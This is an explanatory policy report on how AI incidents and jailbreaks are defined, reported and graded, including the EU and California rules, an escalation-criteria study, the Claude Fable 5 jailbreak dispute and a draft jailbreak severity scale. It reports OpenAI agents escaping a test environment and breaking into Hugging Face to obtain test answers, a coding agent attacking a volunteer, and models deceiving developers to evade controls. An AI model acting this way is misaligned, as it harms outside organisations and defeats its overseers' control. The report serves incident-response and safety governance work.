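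Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the right dose of a drug. If a pharmacist notices in time, the event is a hazard. If a patient takes the dose and recovers, it is an incident, and if the patient dies, it is a serious incident. If the same fault poisons so many patients across a country that its hospitals can't cope, it is a disaster.

The pharmacist's catch is also a near miss, but the OECD has no separate category for near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) explains that the OECD's experts could not reliably tell them from other events that did no harm. Other collections define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database, the largest public one, accepts alleged harms as well as confirmed ones, so an unproven accusation can count as an incident there but not under the OECD's definition.

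### What companies must report

The EU and California attach legal duties to their own terms. The EU's deadlines in this table come from its voluntary code of practice.

| | EU: serious incident | California: critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |
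| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other harm | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or injury may be imminent |

The public can also report incidents in California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). CalMatters (2025) describes the 24-hour rule as depending on what the company believes about the danger, so two companies with the same facts could have different deadlines.

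The EU defines incidents by the harm, however it came about, while California mostly requires a particular kind of event as well. If a chatbot contributes to one user's suicide, the EU's definition covers the death, but California's probably doesn't, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it.

Under the EU code, a company should report a serious theft of a model's weights within five days, but California doesn't require a report until the theft leads to death or injury. Gomez and colleagues object that the developer may see the theft but cannot see what the thief does with the model afterwards.

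California is stricter about deception. If a model deceives its developer to switch off monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, the company may have to report it even if nobody was hurt. The EU Act has no equivalent requirement, and information about near misses reaches the AI Office only as part of other reports and documents.

The EU and California also differ on how firmly a company must link the harm to its model. The EU accepts an indirect cause, and the code asks for a report when a link is reasonably likely. California's "materially contribute" test for catastrophic risk gives a company more room to argue that it doesn't have to report.

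### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues, from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and the think tank The Future Society, published their study in April 2026. They wanted to establish when an AI incident calls for help from other countries. They collected 27 possible considerations from AI laws, incident databases and other industries, and reduced them to eight criteria. A rater goes through them in order:

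1. Did AI help to cause the event, and how confident is the rater?
2. Is the system in scope? The written framework excludes no field, including the military.
3. Has a model given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, has somebody taken the weights of a dangerous model without confirmed containment, or does the developer lack a confirmed ability to stop the system? Any "yes" means immediate escalation to other countries, even before harm occurs.
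4. Does the event share a root cause with recent ones? If so, the rater adds up the harm of the whole group. The time limit is about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a similar kind of use, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. Has harm in any one category reached level 4 or 5? The levels are negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic.
6. Has the harm crossed borders, or does stopping it require action abroad?
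7. Would permanent damage in one country have consequences in another?
8. Was it a severe near miss that could recur at other developers? If so, the result is an alert, which shares information or offers support.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented cases, some of them disputed, and to invented variants of them. Five of the documented cases resulted in escalation, two in an alert and three in a discard.

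| Case | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Security researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
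| Chatbot users across several companies suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code | Alert | Could recur on a larger scale |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | Military use |
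| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI was not a cause of the attack |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated news | Escalate | Part of a pattern that crossed borders |
| Pro-Kremlin websites planted disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalate | Part of a pattern that crossed borders |

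The study by Gomez and colleagues is useful evidence about written criteria, but it doesn't measure how often independent raters would agree. Gomez and colleagues did the grading themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might make some of the judgement calls differently. The closest figure they cite is from the MIT AI Risk Repository, where a language model's severity ratings disagreed with human ones 20% of the time, which they consider too high for decisions about escalation.

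The study does contain some accidental evidence, because in four of the ten cases its gradings conflict with each other or with its own rules:

- The written framework has no military exclusion, yet the targeting case was a discard because of one. Without it the case would have escalated, since the researchers estimated its severity at level 5.
- The rules say to keep a case open when the role of AI is unclear. The ricin plot was a discard although nobody knew whether the accused had used AI.
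- The Grok images count as level 3 in one part of the study and as level 4 or 5, taken together, in another.
- Psychological harm from chatbots is level 3 in the main text and level 4 in an appendix.

The last two cases escalated anyway because the harm had crossed borders. Still, one team using one set of criteria assigned different severity levels to the same facts, and separate organisations would probably disagree even more.

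### The terms that caused trouble

The criteria worked best for a sudden, severe event with a traceable cause, such as the cyber-espionage campaign, and worst for harm that builds up across many people. The severity scale is designed for tangible losses and has no good measure of distress or emotional dependence. It also makes no adjustment for child victims, although the law treats sexual images of children very differently from those of adults.

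"Cause" was also hard to judge in the same cases. Investigators can often trace an intrusion step by step, but it is much harder to tell whether one distressed person would have come to harm without a chatbot, because AI may be one influence among many. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing rates of harm across large groups of users instead.

Even the term "incident" was ambiguous. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of problems such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic found a severe potential for "disempowerment", such as a distorted view of reality, in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. The two companies counted different things, so nobody can add their figures or use them to tell which product is safer. This kind of harm also has no clear beginning or end, so a database could record it as one very serious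 incident or thousands of minor ones. That choice could determine whether it crosses a threshold.

Some legal terms were also hard to apply. A developer that sees only a conversation can't readily measure "serious harm to a person's health". To recognise a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, it would have to work out which duties apply, what breaches each one and how a breach would appear in its data. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes before an incident happens. This seems right, although a substitute can miss cases that a court would later consider serious.

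### Rules from health, finance and nuclear safety

Several of the eight criteria come from fields with longer experience of emergencies. Under the International Health Regulations, national officials assess whether an outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, they must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. For four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, officials must always notify the organization, without going through the questions. Criterion 3 applies that idea to AI help with weapons, stolen model weights and loss of control. Health officials also don't need to confirm the cause before they report, which is why criterion 1 allows for low confidence.

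The method for adding up small events comes from finance. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance set numeric thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, an outage longer than 24 hours or losses above €100,000. Incidents with the same apparent cause count together if they fall within six months. Suppose one software fault disrupts a critical bank service three times in that period and affects 40,000, 35,000 and 30,000 different clients. Only the total, 105,000, passes the client threshold. Neither the EU AI Act nor California's law has such a rule for AI incidents.

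Banks also offer a model for ongoing harm. They expect some fraud every day and escalate when losses rise above an agreed tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for psychological harm, because a constant worldwide problem would otherwise always meet the cross-border test. Companies would first need to agree on what to count.

In nuclear safety, the duty to warn is separate from the severity rating. Under a treaty adopted five months after the Chernobyl accident, a country must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency if radiation from an accident could cross a border, however severe the accident is at home. Countries use the seven-level event scale to inform the public. A similar separation for AI would let governments exchange urgent warnings before agreeing on a severity level.

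These comparisons have limits because a precise threshold is of little use without the data to apply it. Banks know how many clients an outage has affected, and health agencies have long-established systems for tracking disease, but AI incident records are often less complete. In one review of the AI Incident Database, only 214 of more than 750 incidents had detailed labels for the type of harm. More recently, over a third of incidents could not be traced to a known developer.

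### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 12, 2026, covers how companies, governments and others should share information. It argues that the right people need timely warnings about risks such as biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that different channels can reinforce one another.

The Frontier Model Forum's slides for a workshop two days later at NIST, the US standards agency, distinguish information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. They describe information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society to learn and prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body about a "qualifying" event.

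These categories describe types of communication, not levels of severity. A developer that finds a new jailbreak before anyone misuses it could warn other companies through the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. If someone then used the jailbreak to cause a death, the developer might also have to notify a government. The categories help the company choose a channel, but what counts as "qualifying" depends on legal definitions that differ between the EU and California. The Forum had already said in February that it wanted its sharing practices to work alongside incident reporting.

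### Grading the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents run by OpenAI left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were in effect trying to steal the answers to the test, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The broadcaster KQED reported that the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. METR investigated and found that roughly 700 agents directly attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

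Dubach (2026) writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some source-code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in any software it had shipped. No deaths or injuries were reported.

Only California's classification below comes from an official. The others apply the published definitions to these facts.

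| Scheme | Likely classification | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Incident | Whether the intrusion did grave enough harm to be a serious incident |
| EU AI Act | Probably not a serious incident | Whether the exposed data amounted to serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights |
| EU code of practice | Probably a report within five days | Whether the intrusion was a "serious" cybersecurity breach |
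| California's SB 53 | Not reportable | No death, injury or catastrophic harm |
| Gomez and colleagues' criteria | Escalate or alert | Whether OpenAI still had a confirmed ability to stop the agents |

At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Three of the state's four categories require physical injury or catastrophic harm. Whether the attack fits the fourth, deception of the developer, is more debatable. The agents had escaped OpenAI's restrictions, but a rater would also need evidence that they had deceived OpenAI and that the deception had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

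Under the April study's criteria, the rating depends largely on how the rater interprets "confirmed". A strict rater would say that OpenAI had no confirmed ability to stop its agents, which attacked another company for days, and would escalate immediately. A more lenient rater might argue that OpenAI could have shut the agents down as soon as it knew about the attack.

The lenient rater would then look for a pattern. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, so the three companies' cases might count as a group. Even as a group, they might not reach level 4, since the Moltbook exposure was only level 2 or 3. The case would still escalate if it had harmed customers in two countries. Otherwise it would probably lead to an alert, because a worse version could happen at another developer.

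The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company voluntarily disclosed it. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

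An amendment could require a report whenever an AI agent gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, even if nobody is hurt. Developers could apply that rule without estimating the harm. The state would receive more reports of minor events, but it would also learn of attacks like this one without relying on the company to volunteer the information.

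## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak dispute of June 2026

A month before the attack on Hugging Face, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was. They had no common scale for rating it, and customers around the world lost access to one of the most capable AI models for almost three weeks.

### From release to return

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and its less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to a few Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, other outside testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many different harmful requests.

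Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of the safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, as Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026). On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call scheduled for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

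Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*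 (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the shutdown was the goal.

The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests the most likely legal basis was a 2018 export-control law. The Commerce Department regularly uses that law to send companies private letters about chip exports to China, but it had never issued such a broad order for an AI model.

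On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests.

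### Two ratings of the same flaw

Anthropic called the flaw "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's fullest public account on June 13. He wrote that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported the flaw. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is almost certainly serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

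| | Anthropic | The administration |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass gave a user | Help with routine defensive work | Access to the hacking abilities of Mythos |
| Point of comparison | What other public models can do | The exceptional abilities of the model behind the safeguards |
| Main evidence in June | A review of the report, and tests of other models | Amazon's report, calls from other companies and the government's own unpublished tests |
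| Anthropic's response to the warning | It never refused to fix a problem | It refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model |

The two sides were partly assessing different things. The administration gave most weight to the abilities that the safeguards were supposed to contain, while Anthropic looked at the outputs that had got past them. An official told Axios that the government did not consider other companies' models a national security threat because they were less capable than Mythos. By that reasoning, the same jailbreak could be serious in Fable 5 and tolerable in a weaker model, even if the two models gave identical answers.

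Sacks's point about the source is of limited use. The partner's credibility is good evidence that the bypass was real, but Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and did not deny that it worked. That credibility is weak evidence of how much an attacker could gain.

Anthropic published the more specific evidence on that question. With the bypass, Fable 5 had identified software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that three less capable models, its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

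Outside experts mostly supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same problem.

Still, "routine defensive work" is a generous description. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only a few minor, previously known flaws, not the exploit code. Under the categories the company published in July, writing exploits counts as high-risk dual use. A rater who goes by technique would therefore conclude that Fable 5 should have blocked the demonstration, while one who goes by marginal risk would conclude that it added almost no risk, because weaker models could do the same.

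The administration made much larger claims but disclosed little to support them. Officials said the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Other accounts were milder: Quartz (2026) described the safeguards as "partially bypassed", and sources told Axios that Amazon had reached "portions" of the model.

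A China-linked group was also suspected of having gained access to Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Nobody has publicly identified the group or explained how it might have gained access, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the subject when they discussed the jailbreak. If the suspicion was correct, it was a good reason for alarm, but it would not make the Amazon technique itself more powerful.

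The published evidence therefore suggests that the Amazon finding was minor, but it is not conclusive, because Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product and the government has not published its tests. It is also unclear whether the other five companies found the same thing as Amazon. On June 26, the Washington think tank CNAS still considered the severity contested (*Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, 2026).

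The public has only second-hand accounts of what the government's own specialists think, so their views do not settle the question either. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) had rejected Anthropic's first repairs as inadequate. Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a specific gap that needs fixing.

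A different jailbreak of Fable 5 may have been more worrying than Amazon's. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days had extended it to tasks in which the model acts in several steps. CNAS reports this, citing Anthropic's published document about the model. The extended version sometimes let the model take a series of malicious actions with software tools, according to a tester quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). Most reports, however, trace the export controls to Amazon's finding. With a common scale, officials could at least have asked which finding ranked higher.

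### Amazon's several interests

Amazon was an unusual witness because it had many ties to Anthropic. It had invested at least $13 billion in the company since 2023, supplied much of Anthropic's computing power and hosted Claude models on its own cloud. It also belonged to Project Glasswing and competed with Anthropic as a frontier developer.

Amazon's interests conflicted. As an investor and cloud host, it stood to lose money if the government shut down Fable 5, which makes its warning more believable. But it was also a competitor that could gain from a rival's trouble, and it needs the trust of its government customers. None of this proves a motive, and Herrera and Nolan consider it unclear whether Jassy expected the call to lead to export controls.

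It is also unclear who started the tests. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

Jassy had also told Bessent that the cyber abilities of all frontier models were a concern. The government restricted only Anthropic's models, perhaps because the only concrete example involved one of them. After the controls took effect, Amazon stepped back from the negotiations, but it later joined Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and others in drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks.

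### The talks between the White House and Anthropic

On Saturday, June 13, Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, held calls with Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown and the company's policy chief, Sarah Heck, according to Quartz. Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday. By Tuesday the talks were deadlocked and the controls were still in place.

One obstacle was the standard Anthropic had to meet. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, but many security experts told Herrera and Nolan that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that no technical fix is known. Such a standard amounts to a scale with two levels, safe and unsafe, on which every model on the market would be unsafe. Anthropic argued that applying it to the whole industry would essentially stop new releases.

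According to Herrera and Nolan, Politico reported on June 18 that the government and Anthropic were working on a deal that would restore access to the models and commit both sides to developing a joint framework for judging when future jailbreaks posed a serious danger. This shifted the question from whether a bypass existed to how serious it was.

The new classifier did not block every attempt, so the government evidently accepted an imperfect safeguard in the end. Anthropic also promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. It said it would work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary industry standard.

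In August the administration completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the text was still unpublished in September. So outsiders can't check whether the framework defines how severe a jailbreak must be before the government acts.

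### Whether a common scale would have prevented the ban

The lack of a shared scale made the dispute worse. Less than two days passed between Jassy's call and the shutdown, and in that time officials and Anthropic had to argue about what "serious" meant as well as what Amazon had found. If they had already agreed to compare a jailbreak's results with what other public models could do, they could have run Amazon's test on GPT-5.5 together and produced a result that would have been hard for either side to dismiss.

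The uncertainty also affected other companies. Axios reported that in early July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold while the company held daily technical discussions about its release, and that OpenAI had not been able to follow the talks with Anthropic. OpenAI had nowhere to look up which kinds of jailbreak the government would tolerate.

But a good deal of evidence suggests that the dispute was about more than severity. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, because a foreign organisation that officials linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations and later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the company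 quickly cut off the firm's access when asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might simply be an "attitude fix". According to Fox Business's sources, officials had told the company that Fable 5 would be the first test of an executive order on AI security President Trump signed on June 2. One source said Anthropic brushed off the warning when it came. A source close to the company denied this and said officials had provided no details on the first call.

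An earlier dispute may also have contributed to the export controls. Earlier in 2026, the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and is challenging the label in court. Sacks denied that this dispute influenced the export controls. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, could not tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or being extremely cautious about national security.

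Authority was unsettled even within the government, and a severity scale doesn't establish which agency should apply it. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and some White House allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

Neither severity nor politics alone explains the dispute. Anthropic presented its evidence about weaker models from the first day, but the controls lasted another 18 days. That evidence should have mattered more if severity had been the only issue. Politics alone makes it hard to explain why CAISI and the NSA tested the repairs in such detail, or why the controls ended after agency heads approved them. The new promises to the government may also have restored some trust, so the effect of the technical repair cannot be isolated.

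A common scale would probably have shortened the argument over Amazon's finding, but it might not have prevented the ban. Even if Anthropic had rated the jailbreak 1 out of 4 by agreed rules, officials who already distrusted the company would have wanted someone else to check the rating. This is one reason CNAS wants government agencies to reproduce and assess jailbreaks themselves. If those agencies had also rated it 1, the administration could still have restricted the models over the suspected Chinese access, but it would have had to defend the decision on those grounds rather than on the jailbreak.

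## Scales for grading jailbreaks

Companies and governments need to rank jailbreaks because they can't expect to eliminate them all. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. A developer that learns of ten new jailbreaks in a week therefore has to decide which to fix first, and a government has to decide which, if any, justify taking a model offline.

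In early July, days after the US government lifted its export controls on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels and covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic modelled it on CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing.

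### How the draft scale works

A rater scores each jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from it. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability describe how quickly it could become a real-world problem.

| Axis | What the rater judges | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The model works at the level of an expert, or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
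| Breadth | How many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works for | It works on a single software flaw | The same technique works for many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, or on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

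Anthropic's criteria for capability gain and ease of weaponisation involve different skills. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help an experienced hacker or only a novice, while ease of weaponisation depends on how good the user has to be at prompting language models. A jailbreak that produces excellent attack code only after a week of expert prompting would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponisation.

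Unreliable output reduces capability gain. If a jailbroken model reports 50 flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out those two, even though the model was supposed to replace the expert's judgement.

The rater then works out the level in four steps:

1. Score capability gain, for which the maximum is 4. If the score is zero, stop. The jailbreak is CJS-0, or "Informational", whatever it would have scored on the other axes.
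2. Otherwise, score the other three axes and add up all four scores.
3. Convert the total into a provisional level: CJS-0 (None), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical).
4. Consider whether the provisional level understates the danger. The rater may raise it but may not lower it.

Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4, and a tester finds a prompt that makes a model write exploits for publicly known flaws. The exploits would save an expert a little time (capability gain 1). The prompt works for most common types of flaw (breadth 3) and succeeds on the first attempt (ease 4). It took several weeks to find, and only the tester and the developer know it (discoverability 1). The scores add up to 9.

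Anthropic lists three reasons for raising a level. A single output may be dangerous enough by itself, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. The developer may have no quick way to block the jailbreak. The jailbreak may also become much worse when combined with another that has not been blocked. If the tester's prompt also turned up an unknown flaw in a popular operating system, the rater could raise the level without changing any of the four scores.

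*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples for both ends of the scale. Anthropic assigns CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a harmless example of a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials.

The rule against lowering a level is useful because the rater will often be the company whose model failed. Once the company has scored the axes, it can't use its discretion to make an embarrassing jailbreak look minor, though it can still score the axes too low. Raters are also free to raise a level, so two who agree on every score may publish different levels. Outsiders would learn more if each rating came with its four scores.

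### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used logging component, became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses it to show how the same output can receive different ratings at different times.

In three of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model does essentially the same thing, finding the Log4Shell flaw, but the severity depends on how much an attacker gains. Two examples are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find the flaw. An attacker would gain a great deal, so the jailbreak is rated fairly severe. The third uses a present-day model. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

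This is sensible for a developer deciding what to fix, since stopping a model from finding a flaw that textbooks already describe isn't urgent. But it means a CJS level needs a date. A security team that finds a CJS-3 rating in a year-old report would have to score the jailbreak again before relying on the rating.

It also makes the rating depend on what competitors release. Suppose a jailbreak lets people use one company's model to find flaws that no other model can find, and raters agree on CJS-3. Six months later, a rival releases a model that finds the same flaws for anyone who asks. The jailbreak drops to CJS-0, although hospitals and banks are in more danger than before. The low rating is correct in the sense that fixing the jailbreak would no longer achieve much, but a hospital manager could easily misread it as good news.

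The draft compares a jailbreak with what is available now. Anthropic, however, was rating its models' abilities against a fixed 2023 baseline at the time of the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). A company that used both baselines could find that a model had crossed a dangerous capability threshold, yet rate every known jailbreak of that model CJS-0. Both ratings could be right, but the company would have to explain the difference to its customers.

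Raters would also have to agree on which existing tools count as available. Anthropic's criteria include other AI models among those tools, but a rival's model may do the same work only after somebody has jailbroken it too. If raters count a jailbroken model as available, the company with the weakest safeguards lowers the severity ratings of jailbreaks of everyone else's models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models' safeguards, offers an outside measure, the dollar cost of reliably jailbreaking a model. It found that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attempts.

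Amazon's finding in June would probably be CJS-0 by the Log4Shell reasoning, because Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic's proposed scale therefore favours its own side of that dispute, which is a reason to want outside raters but doesn't make the reasoning wrong. CNAS, which has no model of its own, also puts abilities that people can already get elsewhere at the low end of its severity criteria.

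### Whether the scores should be added up

Anthropic intends the five levels to be exponential, so that each is several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores produces such a scale only if each point multiplies the danger by the same amount. If every point triples the danger, a jailbreak with a total of 2 is nine times as dangerous as one with a total of 0, and a jailbreak with a total of 8 is 3⁸, or 6,561, times as dangerous.

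A point for capability gain and a point for discoverability may not deserve equal weight. The following example compares two invented jailbreaks, again scored from 0 to 4 on each axis.

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponisation | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tool: expert-level help with several kinds of attack, but it takes great skill to use and few people could find it | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
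| Popular trick: slight help with a narrow set of tasks, but it is easy to use and spreading online | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Both jailbreaks total 8, so they receive the same provisional level wherever the cut-offs lie. But if each point of capability gain multiplied the danger by 10, while each point on the other axes only doubled it, the expert tool would come to 10⁴ × 2⁴ = 160,000 and the popular trick to 10 × 2⁷ = 1,280. The expert tool would then be 125 times as dangerous as the popular trick.

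The result reverses if each point of discoverability multiplies the danger by 10 and each point on the other axes doubles it. The popular trick is then 25 times as serious as the expert tool. This might be realistic if thousands of amateurs were waiting for such a trick. Raters need evidence about real attacks to choose between these assumptions. Adding the scores assumes that all four axes matter equally.

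Raters can partly correct for this because they are allowed to raise a level. They could move the expert tool up if it had produced one extremely dangerous result, even though the technique was narrow or unreliable. But they can't move the popular trick down if they think the total overstates its severity. The scale therefore tends to err towards higher levels. That bias is reasonable when the harm could be great, but security teams that receive too many high ratings may stop treating them as urgent.

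The stop at zero capability gain is a more serious problem, because a small disagreement about the model's abilities could move a jailbreak almost the whole length of the scale. Suppose a widely known jailbreak takes no effort and works for every kind of attack, so it scores 4 on each of the other three axes. If the rater thinks the model is no better than other tools and gives it 0 for capability gain, the jailbreak is CJS-0. If the rater thinks the model is slightly better and gives it 1, the total is 13 out of 16, which would presumably be High or Critical. The stop is still right in principle, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is harmless however many people know it.

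Anthropic could reduce this jump by capping the level when capability gain is only 1. It could also multiply the total by a factor that rises with capability gain, so that a small gain never produces a high rating by itself.

### Whether two raters would agree

Researchers and developers already disagree about severity. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave describes the experience of FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Gleave writes that developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute how serious the findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI and so has an interest in how developers treat jailbreak reports. Still, FAR.AI has better contacts than most outsiders, so an unknown researcher probably has an even harder time.

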